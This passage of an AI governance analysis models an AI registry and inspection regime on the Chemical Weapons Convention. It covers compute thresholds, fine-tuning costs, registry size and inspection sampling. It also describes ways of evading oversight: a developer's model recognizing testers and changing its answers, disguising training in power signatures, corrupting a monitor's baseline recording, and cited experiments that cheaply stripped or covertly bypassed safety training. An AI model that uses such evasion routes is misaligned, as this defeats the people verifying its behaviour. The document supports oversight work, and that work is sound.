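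Who must register then depends largely on whether a modified model's total includes the compute used to train the original. The small firm from the previous section used 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune a model that took 3×10^25 to train. If the original compute counts, the firm's version is well above the EU's upper threshold, and so is every hobbyist's version of the same model. If it doesn't, the firm and nearly everyone else who fine-tunes are far below the threshold. The two totals differ by a factor of 3,000, so moving the threshold up or down won't produce a sensible compromise. The chemical rules raise a similar question about products made in several steps, but in the earlier example the choice only changed the total from 150 to 270 tonnes.

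Another choice is whether to register models that a developer never releases. The registry proposal covers only public deployment, partly to spare developers from registering experiments. The chemical precedent supports covering unreleased models too. Since 2004, a plant that makes phosgene and uses it up on site has had to count it, and a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research is in much the same position.

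### Schedules without an agreed ban

An AI version of the schedules would list dangerous capabilities. McKernon and colleagues name five areas: nuclear technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biological design, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy and improve itself. Their usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP, but it falls by a factor of 1,000, to 10^23, for models that were trained mainly on data about these areas or that tests have shown make such work easier. The Convention also lowers its threshold for PSF chemicals, but only by a factor of about seven, from 200 tonnes to 30.

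A chemical firm can tell from a molecular formula whether its product contains phosphorus. Deciding whether a model's training data is "mainly" about biology takes more judgement, and Williams and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate data about biological weapons from data about ordinary biology. A large general model may also have learned more biology than a small specialist one, even though biology makes up only a tiny share of its data. Such a model would fall under the lower threshold only after someone had tested it.

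The treaty draft allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, among other things. These exemptions depend partly on what a developer intends to do, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for hydrocarbons depends only on what a site makes. A medical model that designs drugs might also be able to design poisons.

A bigger problem than these details is that governments have not agreed on a list of forbidden purposes for AI. A declaration of phosgene is useful because they have already agreed what nobody may do with it, whereas an official reading an entry in an AI register would have nothing comparable to check it against.

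Scher and colleagues propose banning superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will for such a ban does not exist. Nobody can measure in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence, so they would presume that any unauthorized run above the limits in their draft is meant to produce it. This reverses the approach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines a chemical weapon by its purpose and treats the quantity of a chemical only as evidence of that purpose.

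A narrower register could rely on existing bans. The chemical and biological weapons treaties forbid states to help anyone make those weapons, whatever the tools. Governments have therefore already agreed on the forbidden purpose for models that might help make either kind of weapon, and lack only a way to find those models. They have not renounced cyberattacks in the same way, and no treaty deals with AI that copies itself.

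### Compute as a substitute for tonnage

Tonnage is a rough measure of potential harm because chemical weapons get used up. An army that has fired its sarin needs to make more before it can attack again. A model's weights do not run out, so one copy can answer millions of requests. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them, as Özcan and colleagues stress. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that people and automated systems had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times by March 2026. Training compute measures the effort that went into the first copy and doesn't indicate how many more copies will be made.

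The treaty's test of quantity also wouldn't work for AI models. If a firm holds far more phosgene than its process could use, that is grounds for suspicion. But one copy of a model is enough for almost any purpose, good or bad, so the number of copies a firm holds doesn't show what it intends to do with them.

The contrast is only partial, because a model does nothing until someone runs it. An attacker who wants thousands of AI agents working at once needs a lot of chips and electricity. For harms that grow with scale, such as mass fraud or hacking, the compute used to run models would be a better counterpart to tonnage than the compute used to train them. No measure of quantity helps much against a harm that needs only one good answer, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, just as tonnage thresholds do little to stop an assassin who needs only a small amount of a chemical.

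Compute is also an unstable measure of what a model can do. A tonne of sarin is as lethal today as it was in 1992, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026 would take about 1.2×10^24 FLOP in 2030, which is below even the EU's upper threshold.

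The number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, including two above 10^26. It projects that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable, while new models with dangerous capabilities can fall below it.

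One remedy is a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That keeps the register short, but it makes the other problem worse. They also report that training compute has been growing four to five times a year. Take 4.5 as the growth rate, and let $C$ be the compute behind today's largest model. After $t$ years, the threshold is $0.1 \times 4.5^t \times C$, and matching today's largest model takes $C/3^t$. The two are equal when

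$$(4.5 \times 3)^t = 10, \qquad t \approx 0.9 \text{ years}$$

A newcomer could therefore match today's best model within about 11 months without having to register. If both trends were half as fast, this would still take less than two years.

The proposals set very different thresholds because they have different aims. McKernon and colleagues want to gather information without burdening developers much, so they set thresholds just above every model that existed in 2024, at 10^26 FLOP, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one) or 10^12 parameters in active use. They expect governments to keep revising these figures. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress, so they would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of their technical body could change a threshold immediately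 for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. The chemical thresholds have stayed the same since the negotiators wrote them.

### Changes too cheap to measure

Williams and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. They also cite experiments in which researchers cheaply undid a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities.

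More recent measurements of the cost seem to be scarce, but it is easy to calculate roughly. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. To fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens, a developer therefore needs about

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

At the prices used in the previous section, that is about three hours on one H100 chip, or $7. In practice the developer would need several chips at once to hold the model and would probably have a few failed attempts, so the bill might be ten times higher. That would still be tiny compared with the thresholds that governments and researchers have suggested. Williams and colleagues, for example, mention 10% of the threshold for original models as a possible threshold for people who modify them.

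| Change or threshold | FLOP | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuning in this example | 4.2×10^18 | $7 |
| Treaty draft: training runs that need approval | 10^22 | $17,000 |
| Treaty draft: ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | $170,000 |
| 10% of the EU's upper threshold | 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| The EU's one-third rule, for the largest models | 3.3×10^24 | $5.8 million |

The lowest threshold in the table is about 2,400 times too high to cover the example. One low enough to cover it would also cover a great many student projects.

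A developer can also change models without any training, by combining the weights of existing ones. *Darwin Family* (2026) describes merged models with improved reasoning, which people had downloaded more than 96,000 times by April 2026. A rule that counts only added training compute would record zero for these models.

Small changes to a model can also add up. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of models on the Hugging Face platform and found some lineages nearly 40 generations long. If a different person makes each change, everyone can stay below the threshold even if the combined changes exceed it, much like the plant that makes six PSF chemicals at 25 tonnes each.

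Williams and colleagues recognize the problem, and their tentative scheme does not depend on compute alone. Someone who modifies a model would have to register only if the original model is regulated and they either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk. Using a large amount of compute would be one such reason. Williams and colleagues would start by placing duties on the original developers and extend them to modifiers only if evidence of harm builds up. They have found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models so far.

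This test is closer to the general purpose criterion than to a tonnage rule. A person who strips out safeguards to hurt people will not register, but prosecutors could charge them with failing to do so without having to prove what the model was for. National laws against chemical weapons serve a similar purpose below the tonnage thresholds.

### How long the register would be

A register of large models would be much shorter than the OPCW's list of plants. Epoch AI, a research group, projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A register that covered fine-tuned models would be much longer than the OPCW's list. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (baeke.info, 2026), which summarizes its later figures, gives 2.96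 million models.

| What a register might list | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarable chemical facilities, end of 2024 | 5,502 |
| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 (projected) | About 30 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, April 2025 | About 30 |
| Main open language models, early 2026 | About 1,500 |
| Recorded links between a model and a fine-tuned version, 2025 | About 191,000 |
| All public models on Hugging Face, 2026 | 2.96 million |

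The recorded fine-tunes alone outnumber the chemical facilities by 35 to 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because the OPCW counts sites rather than products, and one person can upload dozens of models. But Laufer and colleagues could count only the models whose makers had named the original, and many fine-tuned models are never uploaded to a public platform. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, had more than 18,000 customer organizations by late 2023. Many of them presumably modified nothing, but the total was more than three times the number of sites on the OPCW's list.

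The AI figures also change much faster. The number of OCPFs open to inspection grew by 4% between 2015 and 2024, while the number of public models on Hugging Face grew by nearly 60% in roughly a year.

Developers who modify existing models would probably put little detail in a registration form, since they write little even for their own users. On Hugging Face, developers describe their models in documents called model cards. Laufer and colleagues found that the card of a modified model is about half as long as that of the original, and that about 30% of modified models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

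However, modified models are too popular to ignore. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, and that another 7% went to models that developers had altered at least twice. Far fewer developers make the original models. About two dozen organizations made the 1,500 open models that Lambert and Brand track, and 69% of the new modified versions in February 2026 started from one family, Qwen. A register of original developers would therefore include the source of most modified models, but not the people who modified them.

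### Registering someone other than the fine-tuner

Governments could avoid registering a long list of fine-tuners by registering the companies they depend on. Hosting platforms are an obvious candidate, and *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. The platform already lets people record which model theirs is based on, probably the most useful fact a register of modified models could hold. One company could therefore report on hundreds of thousands of models in a standard format. But people can leave the original model out, use another platform such as ModelScope, or send each other the files directly, so platform registration would mostly cover those with no reason to avoid it.

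Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and report very large jobs. This works for the training of new models, which takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but not for a fine-tuning job that needs three chip-hours and looks like any other small rental.

Developers that keep their weights private have more control over fine-tuning. If customers can fine-tune a model only through the developer's own service, the developer can vet them, examine their data and end their access. Williams and colleagues suggest making such checks compulsory. They also cite an experiment in which researchers got past the checks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and covertly trained it to follow harmful instructions, so such checks would not stop everyone.

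Another option is to register anyone who offers a model to a large number of people. This would cover the services whose mistakes affect the most people, regardless of how much compute went into them. McKernon and colleagues would also require businesses that use advanced models to check that the models are on the register. A developer that failed to register would then lose customers and risk a fine.

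Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people from its own copy, while automated tests may download a small model repeatedly. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads from Hugging Face, according to baeke.info. Downloads are also spread across copies. About two-thirds of the downloads of the *Darwin Family* models were of versions that other people had converted and uploaded again. Asking companies how many people use their services would be better, since they generally know. However, a threshold based on the number of users would still miss a model used only by a terrorist.

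Capability is the trigger most closely tied to danger, and arms control offers some support for using it. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements on how thoroughly they verify compliance. On a 100-point scale, treaties on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, though there were many exceptions, including the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that AI rules could plausibly tighten as capabilities grow, and that reporting duties would carry over to AI more easily than deep access to systems and data.

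If the duty to register depended on a model's capabilities, someone would have to test the model before anyone knew whether the duty applied. McKernon and colleagues considered the tests available in 2024 inadequate, so they relied on compute, data and size until better tests were available. Even with good tests, a law would still need a compute threshold to specify who must run them.

### A scheme with two tiers

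A registry could combine these pieces in two tiers. A few developers would file detailed entries, like those for Schedule 2 sites, and a wider group would file short ones, like those for OCPFs. The thresholds here are only illustrative.

The first tier would cover anyone who uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general model, or more than 10^23 FLOP to train one that specializes in biology, chemistry or hacking, whether or not they release it. Developers would register before training starts and update their entries twice a year. An annual list like the OPCW's would be too slow, because a new OCPF can operate for almost 15 months before it appears there. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about fourfold on the trend described above.

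The second tier would require a one-page entry each year from:

- organizations that spend more than 10^24 FLOP modifying a first-tier model;
- organizations that offer a modified first-tier model to more than a million people a month;
- platforms that host more than 10,000 models for download;
- cloud companies that rent a single customer more than 3,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about three months.

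The compute used to train an original model would not count toward a modified model's total, so most fine-tuners would not have to register. Platforms and large services would have to record the original of every modified model they offer, so that officials could trace a model that caused harm back to its source. Williams and colleagues point to a similar rule in European food law, which requires each business to know who supplied it and which businesses it supplied.

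Roughly 15 to 25 developers would register at the end of 2026 if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP and each developer had three or four models above it. This estimate assumes about 65 such models, which the Kumar and Manning figures imply with steady growth from 30 in April 2025 to their central forecast of 165 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI has identified 33 by name, which is a minimum. The figures in the other rows are guesses.

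| Group | Estimated registrants |
|---|---|
| First tier: developers of large general models | 15 to 25 |
| First tier: developers of specialized models | 20 to 100 |
| Second tier: heavy modifiers and large services | 100 to 500 |
| Second tier: platforms and cloud companies | 20 to 60 |
| Total | 155 to 685 |

The total is equivalent to between 3% and 12% of the OPCW's 5,502 facilities. Even if the true numbers were three times the guesses, the register would have only about 2,000 entries. The register would become unmanageable if the second tier included everyone who fine-tunes a first-tier model, because that would probably add tens of thousands of organizations and many individuals.

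The drawback of the short list is that it leaves out the $7 fine-tune, the merged model and the small firm that adapts a model for lawyers. The register would normally include the developer of the original model and perhaps the platform that hosts the new version. If someone modified an open model at home and kept it there, the register would not show the change.

The scheme would also need rules about which country registers whom. A chemical plant falls under the country where it stands. For AI, the simplest rule would be for developers to register where they have their headquarters and for services to register in each country where they operate. A Brazilian company that offers a modified Chinese model would then name the original model when it registers in Brazil, and officials could look for that model on China's list. The OPCW compares countries' reported imports and exports in a similar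 way, but matching names should produce fewer mismatches than matching tonnages. Governments would have to share their lists, and they currently have no AI counterpart to the OPCW through which to do so.

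## How registered AI developers could be inspected by sampling

Like chemical inspectors, inspectors at an AI developer would check its declaration and look for forbidden activity, but most of the evidence would be in computer files instead of tanks and pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking four claims. A developer that wanted to cheat would do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

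| Claim to check | Closest chemical check | Main evidence | How far along it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained its declared models as it reported | Production records and mass balance | Training logs; re-running part of the training | Tested on small models |
| The models have the required properties, such as working safeguards | Sampling and analysis | Repeating the developer's tests | Possible now, but easy to get wrong |
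| Declared data centers did no other large jobs | Tour of the plant | Chip counts, power use, network traffic | Simulations and small experiments |
| There are no hidden data centers | Challenge inspection | Satellite images, sales records, informants | Works for very large sites |

### Checking a declared training run

An inspector could start with a mass balance for compute. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100 chips over 40 days. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second, those chips could have done

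$$10^{4} \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (40 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The developer would have to explain the other 4×10^24 FLOP. Breakdowns and failed experiments could easily account for it, but that much compute could also train about 40 models at the 10^23 FLOP threshold suggested earlier for specialized models. The accounting can therefore rule out a second very large run, but not a small one.

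A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method, designed for scientific research, in which the developer divides a run into short segments and saves the model at the start and end of each. The developer then publishes a code that commits it to the contents of these files without revealing them. A random draw picks the segments to check only after the code is published, so the developer cannot prepare the right ones in advance. The checker loads the model from the start of a chosen segment, repeats the training steps on the same data, and tests whether the result is close enough to the model saved at the end of that segment.

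This is the chemical lottery again, applied within a single run. Each draw is cheap, so the checker can make hundreds. If a developer faked 1% of the segments, 300 random checks would include at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If it faked only one segment in 10,000, the chance would be 3%.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the data the developer has to keep by recording a short fingerprint of the model and its data at every step. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The method has not yet been shown to work on leading models, which are far larger.

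Both methods require the developer to keep the right records from the first day of training. A chemical firm keeps production records anyway, but an AI inspector who arrived after an unrecorded training run would have little to replay. Registration would therefore have to require these records. Even perfect records would show only that the declared run produced the declared model. They would not rule out that the developer had trained another model elsewhere.

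### Retesting the model

An inspector would check safeguards by repeating the developer's own tests and adding some secret ones. The results would be harder to interpret than those of a chemical analysis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can compare with objective standards, but that no equivalent method can reveal an AI system's harmful effects in advance. If a model fails to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may lack the knowledge, or the tester may have prompted it poorly.

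How much an inspector can learn without a visit depends on how the developer releases the model.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model | Private fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test it | Anyone | Customers, through the public product | Only its owner |
| Can outsiders confirm that they tested the real model? | Yes, for the published file | Only with the developer's help | No |
| What a visit could add | How the developer trained it | Internal versions, versions without safeguards, and logs | Evidence that it exists |

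Testers can spend as long as they like on an open-weight model, and can try to remove its safeguards. An inspectorate could test every registered open model from its own offices, so a lottery for visits makes little sense for this testing. But the published weights don't include the training data or procedure, so testers could find that a model is dangerous without learning why, or whether the developer declared its compute correctly.

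Testers of a closed model see only what the developer lets customers see. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognize testers from their questions or internet addresses and change the model's answers. Public testing also misses models that a developer uses only internally. Visits are most useful in these cases, because inspectors could compare the model they test with the one that is running.

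A private fine-tune is the hardest case because an inspector would first have to learn that it had happened, and the modification in the previous section took about three chip-hours. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to jobs that use thousands of chips for months, but they suggest that special chip features or devices on a data center's network might keep a closed model's weights encrypted and account for every use of them. Nothing similar is possible once the weights are public, so open-weight models are the hardest to track after release, even though they are the easiest to test when they come out.

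### Looking for undeclared training

Training leaves a pattern in a data center's electricity use. The chips calculate at full power, then slow down while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern in simulated readings from a meter on a building's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

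At a 1% false alarm rate per five-minute period, a compliant data center would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. But when monitoring covered a full day, the method caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found, with a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%.

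These results come from a mathematical model of a data center. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also trigger an alarm. The simulated data centers always ran a few small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, which the method treats as normal. It is meant to find a job that dominates the data center, so it would miss a $7 fine-tune.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method on real hardware, using a sensor around a chip's power cable. In 23 hours of recordings, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the periods with forbidden training, including training with five kinds of disguise. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate each monitored chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year.

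The method uses an initial recording of permitted work as its baseline. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the system may later classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to supervise the recording, and probably return to check the sensors and their seals.

Counting chips is simpler. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 paper, describes live video tours in which an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera, and rates the technique as relatively established. A count shows what a data center could do, much as a list of reactors does for a chemical plant. To learn what the data center did, inspectors could record the traffic between it and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. Someone would still have to work out from the recordings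 whether the developer had broken a rule.

None of this helps with a data center that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find most data centers with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, because these need about 10 megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. The smaller a data center is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The training times below assume the same chip speed as before.

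| Size of hidden cluster | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Unusually large cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like a hospital's | 10 months | 3 days |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-meter container | 8 years | 29 days |

So satellites offer reasonable protection against a secret training run at the threshold for large general models, at least if the operator is in a hurry. They offer almost no protection at the threshold for specialized models, which someone could reach in a month with a container of chips.

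Sales records can narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of the rest could be traced with further work, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. They also cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### What inspectors could do today

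*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections of data centers as deployable now. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, had earlier judged that such inspections needed some more research but no breakthrough. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think rules on data-center computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. The apparent disagreement comes mostly from different expectations of what an inspection would establish. Inspectors can already walk through a data center and count chips, but they cannot yet prove to a suspicious foreign government what those chips computed.

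Harack and colleagues see two ways to do this. One uses security features that some leading chips already have, which let two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The other adds new monitoring devices to the network. They think these devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas designing new features into chips and replacing enough old chips would take years. Baker and colleagues add that interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

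*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful guide to what a visit is worth. It defines four levels of audit, though its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can find | What they would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
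| 2 | Months | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Even fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

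In January 2026 they called level 1 the best current practice and recommended that the leading companies reach level 2 soon. They thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began quickly. An inspectorate that started work now could therefore check a developer's declared models fairly well, but would have to take the developer's word that it had no others.

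### Ideas from other arms control treaties

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and propose a new AI inspectorate modeled on the OPCW. It would work in three layers:

- a permanent monitoring network, which would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing;
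- on-site inspections in response to anomalies or government requests, plus routine visits to the most important facilities;
- challenge inspections that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically.

The proposal would not select ordinary developers at random for inspection. It also reverses the OPCW's priorities by making visits a backup to the monitoring instead of the main check. That fits the evidence on power meters, which can record a building's power use all year, while inspectors are there for only a few days.

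No government has ever been willing to request a challenge inspection from the OPCW. Triggering these inspections automatically is meant to solve that problem, but it would require very reliable alarms. If 100 data centers each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, inspectors would make about 36 unnecessary challenge inspections a year. It would be better for an alarm to prompt questions first, and an inspection only if the answers were poor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests other triggers less prone to technical error, such as credible reports from outsiders or a developer's failure to file.

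*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check countries' nuclear programs, and discusses three in detail. It rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium, and that of compulsory inventories of data-center hardware as low, because no international body has the power to demand them. But inspectors, who cannot account for chips that nobody has listed, would need these inventories most.

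### A lottery among 500 developers

Suppose the register has 500 developers, which is within the range estimated in the previous section. The OPCW inspected 3.1% of eligible OCPFs in 2024. At that rate, inspectors would make 15 visits a year. A single violator would have a 3% chance of a visit each year and a 26% chance over ten years. If there were five violators, inspectors would have a 14% chance of visiting at least one of them in a year.

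These odds are almost the same as for chemical plants, because they depend on the share of sites visited and hardly at all on the number of sites listed. But AI changes much more in ten years than chemical plants do, and a record-breaking model can become ordinary in two or three.

The situation is different if a few developers account for most of the risk. Suppose that when one serious violation occurs in a year, there is a 90% chance that one of the 20 largest developers committed it.

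| Plan | Visits a year | Chance of visiting the violator |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 500 | 15 | 3% |
| Random choice of 15 from the 20 largest | 15 | 68% |
| All 20 largest | 20 | 90% |
| All 20 largest, plus a lottery for 15 of the others | 35 | 90.3% |

Inspectors choosing at random from all 500 developers would need 450 visits to match the 20 targeted ones. The 90% is an assumption, but targeting the 20 largest developers is better than choosing at random as long as they account for more than 4% of the risk, which is their share of the list. If they accounted for only 30%, visiting them all would still give a 30% chance of reaching the violator, compared with 4% for 20 random visits.

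The 15 extra visits in the last plan add almost nothing to the odds in the table, but they are worth keeping as a deterrent. If inspectors only ever visited the 20 largest developers, one of those developers could move a forbidden project to a small partner and know that no inspector would come.

The quality of the visits matters at least as much as their number. At level 1 or 2, auditors would probably miss an undisclosed training run even if they visited all 20 developers every year. If better methods gave them a 50% chance of noticing it, the 90% in the table would fall to 45%.

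Auditing all 20 at level 2 would cost at least $20 million a year, less than the €33.2 million the OPCW budgeted for verification in 2026. Auditing them at level 3 or 4 would cost about $100 million, assuming $5 million each. Level 2 audits of all 500 would cost at least $500 million.

### What would carry over between the United States and China

The Chemical Weapons Convention's equal rules would be the easiest part to apply to AI developers. Both countries could use the same thresholds, forms and selection formula, as all States Parties to the Convention do.

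The cap on visits per country would need changing. If 200 of the 500 developers were American and 120 Chinese, the chemical formula of three visits plus 5% of declared sites would allow 13 visits a year in the United States and nine in China. That is probably enough to visit each large developer once a year, but not every quarter. A shorter register would lower the cap further, to three visits a year if the United States declared only 12 large developers. The cap spares ordinary chemical plants from too many inspections, but it makes little sense for AI, where a handful of companies hold most of the risk.

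The five days' notice that chemical plants receive would also be too long, because a developer could delete logs or move a model in hours. An alternative is to keep resident inspectors at the largest data centers, where they would not need to give notice. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed this kind of inspection. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

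Managed access is harder to transfer to AI. A chemical firm can hide a reaction temperature because inspectors don't need it, but an AI developer's main secrets are its weights, data and training code, which inspectors have to check. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, built and guarded jointly by both countries, that would run the tests on the secret files and release only the results. The technology for this kind of private testing is still immature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that covered only small systems not in commercial use.

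It is less clear who should carry out the inspections. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data, the two sides inspected each other in 95% of cases under bilateral treaties, while treaties with many members used international inspectors about half the time. Wan and colleagues gave their highest verification scores to three treaties between Washington and Moscow and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They argue that the American and Soviet arrangements were strong because the two sides were equally motivated and able to demand thorough checks. A deal between the United States and China might therefore start with mutual inspections, and an international body could take over if other countries joined.

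Mutual inspections last only as long as both governments want them. Russia, for example, halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, according to case studies by Wasil and colleagues.

An international body would struggle to recruit AI inspectors. Inspectors at the OPCW and the nuclear agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, and the same rule would force an AI body to keep replacing people who were hard to hire.

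The OPCW could not inspect AI developers under its present mandate. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that the organisation cannot make a company submit its models for review or reveal the results of internal tests, even tests about chemical weapons. It could advise on such tests if companies or governments asked. Anything compulsory would need a new agreement and new national laws.

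China might also hesitate to declare every chip, since the list would reveal any it had obtained in breach of American export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the two governments would check each other's enforcement, which is a large gap in the research.

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not declarations or inspections. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US government said both believed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*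 (Udinmwen, 2026). They have also started with one of the hardest subjects to inspect, military AI. Harack and colleagues expect that after five years of work, detailed rules on AI weapons would still be only partly verifiable, whereas rules on training in data centers could be fully verifiable.
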